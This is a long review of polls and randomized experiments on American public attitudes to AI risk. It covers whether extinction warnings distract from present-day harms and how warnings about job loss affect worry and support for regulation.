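The clearest evidence comes from *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. It asked "How risky do you think artificial intelligence will be for" society, "the average American" and "you personally", with five possible answers. For society, 48.6% chose one of the two highest levels of risk, compared with 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. The questions were otherwise identical, so the difference must come from whom people had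 in mind.

The same researchers asked about benefits and found no such gap. About a quarter of people expected AI to be highly beneficial for society, and about the same share expected it to be highly beneficial for themselves. So people expect to benefit about as much as others do, but think the harm will fall mostly on others.

Views about work follow the same pattern. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll release, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), reported that 70% of 1,397 adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. Among the 800 who were employed, only 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, commented that people seemed reluctant to "picture themselves on the losing end of that disruption". Since April 2025, the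 share expecting fewer job opportunities had risen from 56%, and the share of workers concerned about their own jobs had risen from 21%.

More workers report personal worry when a poll question includes a milder threat than job loss. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March about how worried they were that AI could cause them to "lose [their] job or see [their] hours reduced." Overall, 29% were worried and 30% were not working, so about 41% of those with work were worried, compared with 30% in Quinnipiac's poll at about the same time. The difference in wording is a likely reason for the gap, since a worker can fear shorter hours without expecting to lose her job.

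Privacy may be an exception to the gap between self and society. When Annenberg's researchers asked about AI's impact over the next ten years, 69% expected it to be negative for personal privacy and data security, compared with 61% for children's safety online and 58% for employment. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that majorities also think AI will put their own personal information at risk. Most people already have information online that they can't take back, which may make this threat harder to see as one that affects only other people.

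Other questions about people's own lives give mixed results. In Pew's February 2026 survey, more adults expected AI to have a negative effect than a positive one, both on themselves and on society. In an Economist/YouGov poll from late May and early June (YouGov 2026), more people expected AI to harm the economy than to help it, but they were split on how it would affect their own lives.

A message such as "AI could take your job" therefore contradicts what most workers believe about themselves, while most already agree that "AI could take millions of jobs." The personal message could change more people's minds, but it is also easier to disbelieve. Polls can't show which of these differences matters more.

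### Concerned about extinction, but is it likely?

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction from AI vary widely, mostly because pollsters ask different questions. In Quinnipiac's poll of adults, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Events over the summer and the difference between adults and registered voters may explain part of the gap. But the two results would be compatible without these factors, since people can be concerned about something they don't expect to happen.

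News reports blur the distinction further. In mid-September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described about two-thirds of respondents in a poll as warning of moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), which appears to cover the same poll, described the response as fear. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), which attributed the poll to Politico, went further in its headline. Many people who judge that there is a moderate risk may not be frightened, let alone terrified.

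People may also use a question about extinction to express a general unease about AI. When Quinnipiac asked in March "How concerned are you about AI", 38% were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. When it asked six months later about a threat to human survival, 38% were again very concerned. Such a close match would be surprising if people were responding mainly to the danger named in the question. But it could be a coincidence, since the polls had different samples and a summer of news came between them.

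Differences in wording matter even more for claims about trends. A 2026 forum post credits the Seismic Foundation with finding that worry about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But in Seismic's own paper, Trippenbach and colleagues describe this concern as "holding steady" at around 60%, citing Seismic's five-country survey. The paper is the better authority on Seismic's data, so the reported fall is best treated as unconfirmed. Comparing everyone who was concerned in one survey with only those who were very concerned in another could produce such a fall by mistake. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were concerned, but only 38% were very concerned.

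Surveys that repeat a question give better evidence on trends. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worry in daily life about AI's possible effects on them and on society. A randomly chosen adult in early 2025 had about a 59% chance of reporting more worry than a randomly chosen adult in April 2023, where 50% would mean no change. Compared with the summer of 2024, the chance was 51%, so most of the increase had come earlier. In Quinnipiac's later polls, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

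It then stayed level, at 53% in September, despite the summer's warnings about rogue agents. This suggests that news about catastrophe doesn't automatically make people more pessimistic about their own lives. The March release reported no question about human survival, so the two polls can't show whether fears about it grew over the same months.

### Has AI become a voting issue?

Worry about AI was already common in 2025, but it didn't take up much of people's attention. In the Pulse survey, 37% worried about AI "only a little bit" in their daily lives and 19% didn't worry at all. This fits AI's low ranking in the five-country survey.

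In The Argument's 2026 poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but this included 25% who did not rank AI as an important issue, leaving only about 2% who both expected extinction and gave AI priority. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 6% of all voters. Rounding makes the estimate imprecise, but people who expected AI to end humanity seem to have been little more likely than other voters to make it a priority.

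This is a problem for a campaign that hopes to raise AI's salience by convincing more people that extinction is likely. The campaign could still succeed, because voters newly convinced by a vivid warning might react differently from those who have held the belief for years. Some of the 27% may also have had no strong belief and picked an answer anyway.

Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't reveal how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. In the same survey, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. This fits Jain's explanation,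 though voters might want to protect factory jobs for reasons that long predate AI.

By the autumn, Claims Journal was calling AI a key issue in the midterm elections and reporting that many candidates from both parties were running against its expansion. Ortutay and Sanders wrote that data centres had become prominent in major races. The Argument's survey took place before the summer's incidents, so AI's 6% may have risen since then. But the economy and living costs still ranked well ahead of AI in the AP-NORC poll that EconoTimes described before the midterms.

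Data centres help explain why candidates found AI a useful campaign issue when few voters named it as a priority. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Most of the same people took part both times, so this was a real change of opinion. Over the same period, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI hardly changed, from 65% to 68%.

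In Quinnipiac's March poll, opponents of a local data centre most often gave electricity costs as a reason (72%), followed by water use (64%) and noise (41%). A voter who is angry about her electricity bill might tell a pollster that her top issue is the cost of living, even if she blames a data centre for it. Questions that ask people to name the most important problem would then miss part of AI's political influence, particularly the part that comes from personal worries, since worries about extinction don't fit under an everyday issue like the cost of living.

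Trippenbach and colleagues responded to AI's low ranking by looking for the people most likely to act. In the five-country survey, respondents placed themselves on fifteen scales, each between two opposite statements about AI or the world. The researchers used principal component analysis, which combines overlapping questions into fewer dimensions, and then a clustering model to sort people into twenty segments. They picked out five segments whose members were more concerned about AI, or had jobs more exposed to it, and were also more inclined towards civic action. They recommend two of these, called "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", partly because their members often vote and know more about AI.

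The average segment has about 500 of the roughly 10,000 respondents, or 100 in each country, so estimates for a single country are rough. The researchers chose these segments because their members were concerned and willing to act, so it is unsurprising that they look like a good audience. Finding them in a survey doesn't show that a message about jobs, children or extinction would persuade them to act.

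### Cheap agreement and uncertain causes

Respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards is better than many because it mentions slower development, but most respondents would not expect a slowdown to hurt them personally. In the same poll, 69% also agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China. Survey respondents can support both aims without making the choice that a legislator who thinks they conflict would face. Claims Journal points out that it is unclear how respondents would rank the two.

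Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, shows that worry about AI doesn't always lead to action. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also brought up *The Terminator*. Of AI in general, he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A poll would count him as worried about both personal and catastrophic risks, but he doesn't sound as though he expects a petition to help.

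Small changes to the answer options can also shift a poll result as much as a year of news does. In March 2026, Quinnipiac reported that 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Annenberg's survey from about the same time found 49% opposed to data centres in their area, but 30% chose "neither", which it offered as an answer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 19% satisfied with the pace of AI and 16% not sure, while the AP-NORC poll reported no unsure group and found that 27% thought the pace was about right. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in both, at 63% and 64%, which makes that finding more trustworthy than most.

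Polls can disagree even on simple comparisons, such as whether younger or older adults are more pessimistic about jobs. Quinnipiac found that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic, with 81% of Generation Z expecting fewer opportunities compared with 66% of baby boomers. Two months later, a CBS News (2026) survey of 2,064 adults found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to foresee job losses. Sponsors also deserve attention, since organisations that want to influence AI policy often write their own poll questions. Examples include Seismic and the AI Policy Institute, which publishes AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026).

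Individual answers are only moderately stable. Annenberg's researchers asked the same people about AI's expected impact on the country in early 2026 and again about four months later. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 would mean that the earlier answers were no help in predicting the later ones. People clearly have opinions about AI, but many of these opinions can change within a few months, even without a campaign.

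Even a stable link between worry and support for regulation would not show that worry causes the support. Fear of extinction also cannot explain all of the support in Quinnipiac's figures. Quinnipiac found that 86% support independent safety standards and 73% are concerned about human survival, so at least 13% of the public supports the standards without being concerned. That is nearly half of the 27% who are unconcerned or have no opinion.

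A shared cause could explain why worry and support often go together. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust could lead someone to believe warnings about both lost jobs and extinction, and to favour safety rules. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe AI as one part of a wider sense of grievance about how society works. If they are right, making such a person more afraid of either danger might add little to her support for regulation, because she would already favour it. Support could also lead to worry, if people who want to restrain technology companies become more willing to believe that AI is dangerous.

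## Experiments that set extinction warnings against present-day harms

Unlike polls, the three randomized experiments by Hoes and Gilardi can show whether a warning about AI changes people's minds. They are the best evidence on whether hearing about extinction leads people to take present-day harms less seriously, and for the most part it doesn't. The evidence on whether hearing about extinction makes people want regulation comes from smaller or less direct studies.

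### What participants read and rated

Study 1 began on February 1, 2024, with 3,000 Americans. Study 2 followed on May 21 with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on June 13 with 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers balanced each sample by ideology and gender and let nobody take part twice.

Each of the three treatment groups read five news headlines with short introductory texts, about either existential threats, immediate risks or AI's benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the treatment was mild. Five headlines are about as many as someone might see in one visit to a news site, and a campaign would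 aim for far more exposure.

The control group read nothing, so its differences from the other groups could partly come from reading news about AI, whatever its topic. The article's text gives estimates only for the existential headlines, so it doesn't show how much headlines about bias or misinformation changed people's views.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The main question in Study 1, which concerned capability, asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. This wording was ambiguous, because someone who thought AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly wouldn't had no clear way to answer. The researchers noticed this ambiguity, and in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all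 three ratings.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P-values correct for the large number of hypotheses.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
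| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
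| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

### A small rise in belief that AI could cause catastrophe

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The studies used separate samples more than four months apart, so such similar results are unlikely to be due to chance.

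The effect was still small, and its size depended on the scale. The increase of 0.25 on the five-point scale is about 6% of the scale's range. The increase of 0.31 on the ten-point scale is about 3% of its range, and it was no longer significant after correction.

These figures concern what AI is capable of, and the text includes no matching estimates of how likely people thought a catastrophe was. A reader can accept that AI might be able to end humanity and still consider that outcome very unlikely.

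People in every group of Study 3 rated immediate risks above existential ones on both capability and likelihood, even those who had just read five headlines about existential threats. The ten-year limit in the likelihood question may have widened the gap, since someone who feared a catastrophe in 2050 could truthfully give a low rating.

Hoes and Gilardi's respondents rated the potential impact of both kinds of risk about equally. This is surprising because voters in the 18-scenario survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought existential risks would be much more damaging than economic or ethical ones. The wording may partly explain the difference. Hoes and Gilardi asked how "significant" the impact would be, and a respondent could reasonably call both mass unemployment and extinction very significant.

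### Did present-day harms seem less serious?

Ratings of immediate risks were higher with the existential headlines in six of the seven estimates in the table, but only one increase, 0.18 points in Study 1, remained significant after correction. If extinction warnings distract the public from immediate risks, as critics argue, the ratings should have fallen.

The exception was the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P-value was 0.051, just above the usual 5 percent threshold, but that threshold is a convention, and a result this close to it deserves to be taken seriously. The drop could also reflect distraction, since a person who has just read about the end of humanity may still believe that algorithms discriminate but think it matters less. If the researchers had stopped there, critics could have cited the result in their favour.

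In Study 3, the same rating rose by 0.11 points (P = 0.45). A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out an effect, so it helps to calculate how large a fall would still be consistent with the data.

1. A P-value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary between repeated samples. Dividing 0.11 by 0.755 gives a standard error of about 0.15.
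2. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which is about 0.29 points here.
3. The interval therefore runs from about −0.18 to 0.40.

At that level of confidence, Study 3 rules out an average fall of more than about 0.18 points on the ten-point scale, equivalent to fewer than one reader in five lowering the rating by one point. The same calculation rules out a fall of more than about 0.19 points for the likelihood of immediate risks and about 0.11 points for capability. A small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as the drop in Study 2 would be well above these limits.

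The two studies are hard to reconcile because their estimates differ by 0.53 points. The P-value in Study 2 was below 0.005, so its standard error was at most about 0.15, and the gap between the estimates is more than 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in ninety pairs of studies. However, this is the most striking of several comparisons, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

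Differences in design could also have contributed. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. In Study 2 each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, but in Study 3 they rated all of them in random order. Many people in the Study 3 control group would therefore have read several statements about existential risk before they rated a present-day harm. If reading about existential risk makes other harms seem smaller, it would have affected the control group too and hidden part of the difference. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points, under 2% of the scale.

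*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* draws a stronger conclusion from the experiments, that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Its title also suggests that one worry about AI tends to add to another. The 0.18-point increase in Study 1 fits this idea, as does Rethink Priorities' finding that people who agree with one statement of concern about AI tend to agree with others. But the increases in Study 3 were smaller and didn't survive correction, so the evidence that worries add to each other is only a little better than the evidence for distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich announcement of the results, saying only that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

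### Ratings and attention

Rating scales can easily miss whether extinction warnings distract people from present-day harms. Someone can rate both extinction and biased algorithms nine out of ten, even though they can't spend the same hour reading about both. Ranking the risks requires people to choose between them, so it comes closer to measuring the distraction that critics fear.

Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rank risks by impact and, in Study 2, by likelihood. They also asked how important other societal issues were, which could show whether alarm about AI reduces concern about anything else. These were among the 19 outcomes they measured across the studies. The article's text doesn't report the results for either, so for now the published case that extinction warnings don't distract from present-day harms depends on ratings.

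The experiments also measured only how people answered soon after reading a few headlines, whereas critics were worried about months of coverage in which one story crowds out another. Experiments that assign headlines cannot detect this kind of distraction, such as when a reader never sees an article about wrongful arrests because an editor chose one about superintelligence. All three studies took place before the AI hacking incidents of 2026. Similar headlines might have less effect now that extinction is a more familiar subject, or more if recent events have made them easier to believe.

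### Making a danger easier to picture

Other experiments kept the danger the same and changed how it was described. In one, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk. The risks were facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics about the scale of the problem. The researchers measured participants' concern about AI before and after they read the story.

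Every story increased concern, but the versions about one victim increased it significantly more than those with statistics, and participants rated them as more vivid. Once the researchers accounted for vividness, the choice between a victim and statistics had no detectable effect of its own. This supports the prediction that a stranger's story can raise worry without threatening the reader, at least for AI. It also conflicts with the failed attempt to replicate the identifiable victim effect in charitable giving, though giving money away is harder than reporting concern.

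The role of vividness is less certain than the main result, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of victim but only measured how vivid each story seemed. A reader who was already upset by a story may have called it vivid for that reason.

The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others resembled news reports. An imagined danger can therefore worry people if the story has an identifiable victim and a clear sequence of events. Campaigners could try the same with extinction, but a story about one person killed by a chemical weapon is much easier to tell than one about the death of everyone. None of the stories described extinction, and the study measured concern without asking about support for any regulation.

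### Audiences before and after

A simpler method is to question the same people before and after they hear an argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used this method at the Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

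Survey respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. They chose from broad ranges, and among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose by one range, from about 50% to about 70%. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer twice.

This is weak evidence about the public for several reasons, the first being that the attendees were already more worried about AI than most people. Before Soares spoke, they put the chance of catastrophe at about ten times the 5% median from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. And 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a national poll in July 2023. Agreement had almost no room to rise, and it was 96% after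 the event.

Only about half of the roughly 180 people who attended answered both surveys, and forty completed the first but not the second. If the talk bored or annoyed those forty, their absence would make it look more persuasive than it was. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk, though he and Kestin acknowledge the self-selection and the missing answers.

The most useful result is the difference between newcomers and experts. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. These groups are tiny, but the pattern suggests that an hour of argument can change the minds of curious people who have heard little about the subject. A campaign can't expect the same effect on people who would never attend the talk.

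*Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes an earlier attempt with people who were much less worried at the start. In ten surveys of 50 people each, participants saw a media item about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, an increase of almost 7 points, close to the one at Harvard. The share who became more aware of the danger ranged from 26% to 64% across media items, but with only 50 people per survey, each figure has a margin of error of more than 10 points.

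Neither study had a control group. Hoes and Gilardi's randomized experiments are better evidence that extinction messages change beliefs, and they suggest the effect is modest.

### From worry to support for rules

A campaign for regulation needs public support as well as worry. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked people whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign one. In Study 2, they added questions on support for AI governance and policies. The article's text doesn't report the results for any of these questions. This omission doesn't show that the headlines had no effect on the answers, since the article is short and concentrates on the distraction hypothesis.

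The omission is easy to overlook when others cite the study. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) argues that extinction is a poor message for building public pressure, but it also cites the experiments as good news because the warnings don't reduce other concerns. Both points can be true, since a message may win few supporters for its own cause without harming others.

The most direct evidence that a warning about catastrophe can increase support for regulation comes from a master's project with 1,200 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the danger, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

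The fearful article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% chose the highest point on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share choosing the lowest point was a third of the control group's. Support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines was higher among readers of all three articles than in the control group, but the differences between the three were not significant. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article.

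Two beliefs help to explain this. Compared with readers of the fearful article, readers of the hopeful one thought regulation would work better and found what they read more credible. Fear also went with support for the agency, so a frightening message can still help, though disbelief may offset some of its effect. These explanations rest on correlations, because the experiment measured people's beliefs rather than assigning them. The hopeful article also gave readers extra information about possible solutions, so the two articles differed in more than emphasis.

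Support for a six-month pause in some AI development followed a different pattern. The fearful article increased it most, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to want a pause. A plausible explanation is that people must be alarmed to want AI development stopped, but must believe that rules can work to want it regulated. If so, extinction warnings may suit campaigns for a pause better than campaigns for a regulator.

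The fearful and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say that they would look for information or start a conversation about AI risks over the next six months, but nobody checked whether they did. The student who ran the project wrote all the articles and has warned that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She used only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the writing could have caused the differences. The results justify a larger experiment, but they are too weak to use for choosing a slogan.

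A larger experiment from May 2024 tested a warning that combined several more ordinary harms. About 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI, and some then read a mock news article. A positive article of about 400 words described benefits for health care, jobs, public safety and education. A negative one covered the same subjects and warned, for example, that pupils might stop learning to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

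The negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on daily life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale and their support for further AI development by 0.67. It raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points, which was statistically significant (P = 0.008) but about a quarter as large as the change in expectations. The positive article made people more optimistic without making regulation seem less important to them.

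People can become much more pessimistic about AI while their support for regulating it rises only slightly. Some may already have rated regulation as very important, leaving little room for an increase. Others may dislike government rules or doubt that they work.

The exact effect sizes are somewhat uncertain because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article to read. The final control group had 1,330 people, compared with 829 for the positive article and 877 for the negative one. If the groups started out equal in size, the rule removed many impatient people from the article groups but none from the control group, so the groups were no longer fully comparable. The negative article also combined many harms, so the experiment can't show whether lost jobs, surveillance or poor schooling had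 the most effect.

A much shorter message had much less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some participants in a national survey read a single sentence saying that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among them, 58% among people who read neither this warning nor a positive message, and 59% among those who read that AI could improve lives. Adding pictures of menacing film robots to the warning made no difference. Because the warning mentioned both extinction and everyday disruption, the small difference in support can't be attributed to the mention of extinction alone.

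Asking people directly whether a message changed their minds gives much more favorable results. In a pilot study, Wilson had participants read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People are poor judges of how much a text has changed them, and may say it did to be polite, so these figures don't reliably show that the text increased support for regulation at least as much as worry. An experiment that compares separate groups avoids this problem because participants don't have to report a change.

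The randomized experiments therefore provide evidence only that warnings about AI, catastrophic or ordinary, can increase support for regulation, and that the increase doesn't closely follow the rise in worry. No published result compares how extinction warnings and present-day warnings affect support for the same rule. Hoes and Gilardi had different groups read the two kinds of headline and asked them about policies and a petition. Their data are in a public archive, so other researchers may be able to make that comparison without a new experiment.

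## Experiments on threats to people's own jobs, money and privacy

Many of the present-day harms in Hoes and Gilardi's headlines happen to other people. Experiments about work use more personal threats. Researchers have told people when AI will replace workers, how likely job loss is in their own occupation, or whether people like them will end up better or worse off. These messages often change beliefs or worry, but they change policy views less often, and the effect depends on which policy the researchers ask about.

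Regulation, such as a limit on automation, restrains AI, while redistribution, such as a basic income paid for by higher taxes, compensates the people AI hurts without restraining it. A worker who expects to lose her job could reasonably want one without the other. She might also want the government to pay for retraining, which neither restrains AI nor compensates her.

### Job losses that come sooner

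In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether job losses to AI alarm people more when they are forecast to come sooner. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group saw no date.

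According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts with earlier dates, the nearest being 2026, generally did not increase concern about job loss. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or spending on retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read forecasts, these participants were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

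Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss on its own. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that people may have found the distant date more credible, but the experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, a campaign that gives an earlier date for a threat also makes the threat harder to believe.

The experiment was large enough to detect fairly small effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and a comparison between two of them had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. A large effect of the date on policy views is therefore unlikely. However, participants were never told that they would be among the workers who lost their jobs, so an electrician, for example, could have fully believed the forecast and still felt safe.

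*Governing Artificial Intelligence* found in surveys across seven countries that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulating it, and that political ideology makes no difference. But Menon and Zhang's forecasts increased concern without increasing support for limits on automation. Either the link in surveys isn't causal, or the increase in concern was too small to affect support.

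### Job losses in the reader's own occupation

Zhang had already run three experiments on automation. *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports that making people more aware of automation at work did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. Some of the information concerned participants' own jobs. According to Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), the information changed people's factual beliefs about the risk but not the policies they wanted.

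Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* did find an effect on policy preferences. They asked a representative sample of American workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to robots or AI. More fearful workers were more inclined to join a union or retrain, and preferred higher taxes and larger government handouts. These were only correlations, so the researchers also gave workers figures on the chance of job loss in their own occupation. The figures changed workers' preferred levels of taxation and handouts, but not their plans to protect themselves against job loss.

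This is surprising because workers in the AI focus groups saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely thought of government. Golin and Rauh may have found an effect when Zhang did not because they asked about taxes and payments, while Zhang asked about preparing workers for new technology. In the wider research that Haslberger and colleagues review, people whose jobs are at risk from technology tend to prefer compensation to training. Neither Zhang's result nor Golin and Rauh's shows that a threat to someone's occupation makes them want rules for AI.

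The best evidence that it does comes from an unpublished 2025 experiment by Massimo Anelli and colleagues. They showed workers videos of language models doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected support for restrictive policies, including AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for traditional redistribution. It doesn't give the size of the effect.

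A video of this kind presents a personal threat, but it also shows that AI can already do the work. An accountant who watches a model prepare accounts may want regulation because her job is at risk or because she hadn't realized the technology was so good. To separate these two reasons, researchers could compare her reaction with that of an accountant who watches a model do a lawyer's work.

Dollman (2025), in *AI Dislocation and Economic Ideology*, gave people a more direct forecast. Everyone in his experiment read that AI would upend the economy and that the winners and losers were hard to predict. They then answered four questions about their work and education, supposedly so that an algorithm could calculate how AI would affect them. Dollman actually assigned the results at random, telling half that people with their profile would probably lose prestige and relative income, and the other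 half that such people would gain both.

The forecast had no detectable effect on any of four measures of economic ideology: support for capitalist values, agreement with socialist or free-market statements, hostility towards people at the top of society, and willingness to tax the rich heavily even if the poor received less as a result. Dollman did not ask about regulating AI, and the attitudes he measured are closer to views on redistribution.

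Dollman's experiment is also weak evidence that personal forecasts don't matter. With 178 participants in two groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations, which would be large for a short text, and smaller differences were more likely to be missed. It had no control group, so we can't tell whether both forecasts moved people in the same direction. Dollman took the participants from a larger study, keeping only those who sided with neither Israel nor the Palestinians in the Gaza conflict, and they were less interested in politics than the people left out.

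Many participants also didn't accept their results. Some suspected that the researchers had made them up, and others pointed out they were retired or close to it. Even among people who received good news, 23% responded negatively. People could also disbelieve a campaign that told them AI would take their jobs.

Dollman doubts that news about a person's economic future has no effect on their politics. He adds that in other research even winning a lottery has had inconsistent effects on economic ideology, so a paragraph of text was unlikely to have much effect.

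### Job losses across the economy

Battiston and colleagues tested a warning about the labour market as a whole. Their experiment, the largest in this group, ran from October 10 to November 4, 2024, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read one of three short statements by a fictional politician, or none. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers from automation and AI. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. A balanced statement combined the two.

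In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer.

However, "intervene" could refer to many different policies, and the warning made much less difference when participants chose from a list of nine specific ones. The table gives the change in support compared with the control group, in percentage points. The figures for specific policies average the three countries' estimates, weighted by sample size.

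| What people supported | Pessimistic statement | Optimistic statement |
|---|---|---|
| Some intervention by politicians | +6.7 | −2.6 |
| Taxing firms that use robots | +1.9 | −1.9 |
| Stronger regulation or breaking up big technology companies | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Redistribution, such as a basic income or higher minimum wage | +2.2 | +2.3 |
| Education and training | +2.4 | +4.6 |

Support for regulating technology companies rose by about the same amount whether people had read that AI would destroy jobs or create them. The same was true of support for redistribution. Reading any political statement about AI may have made people a little more interested in policy, but the threat itself added almost nothing. This helps explain why the paper's discussion says the statements did not increase demand for either kind of policy, even though the estimates show small increases. Only support for the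 robot tax moved in opposite directions, and that tax is the listed policy most plainly connected to machines replacing workers.

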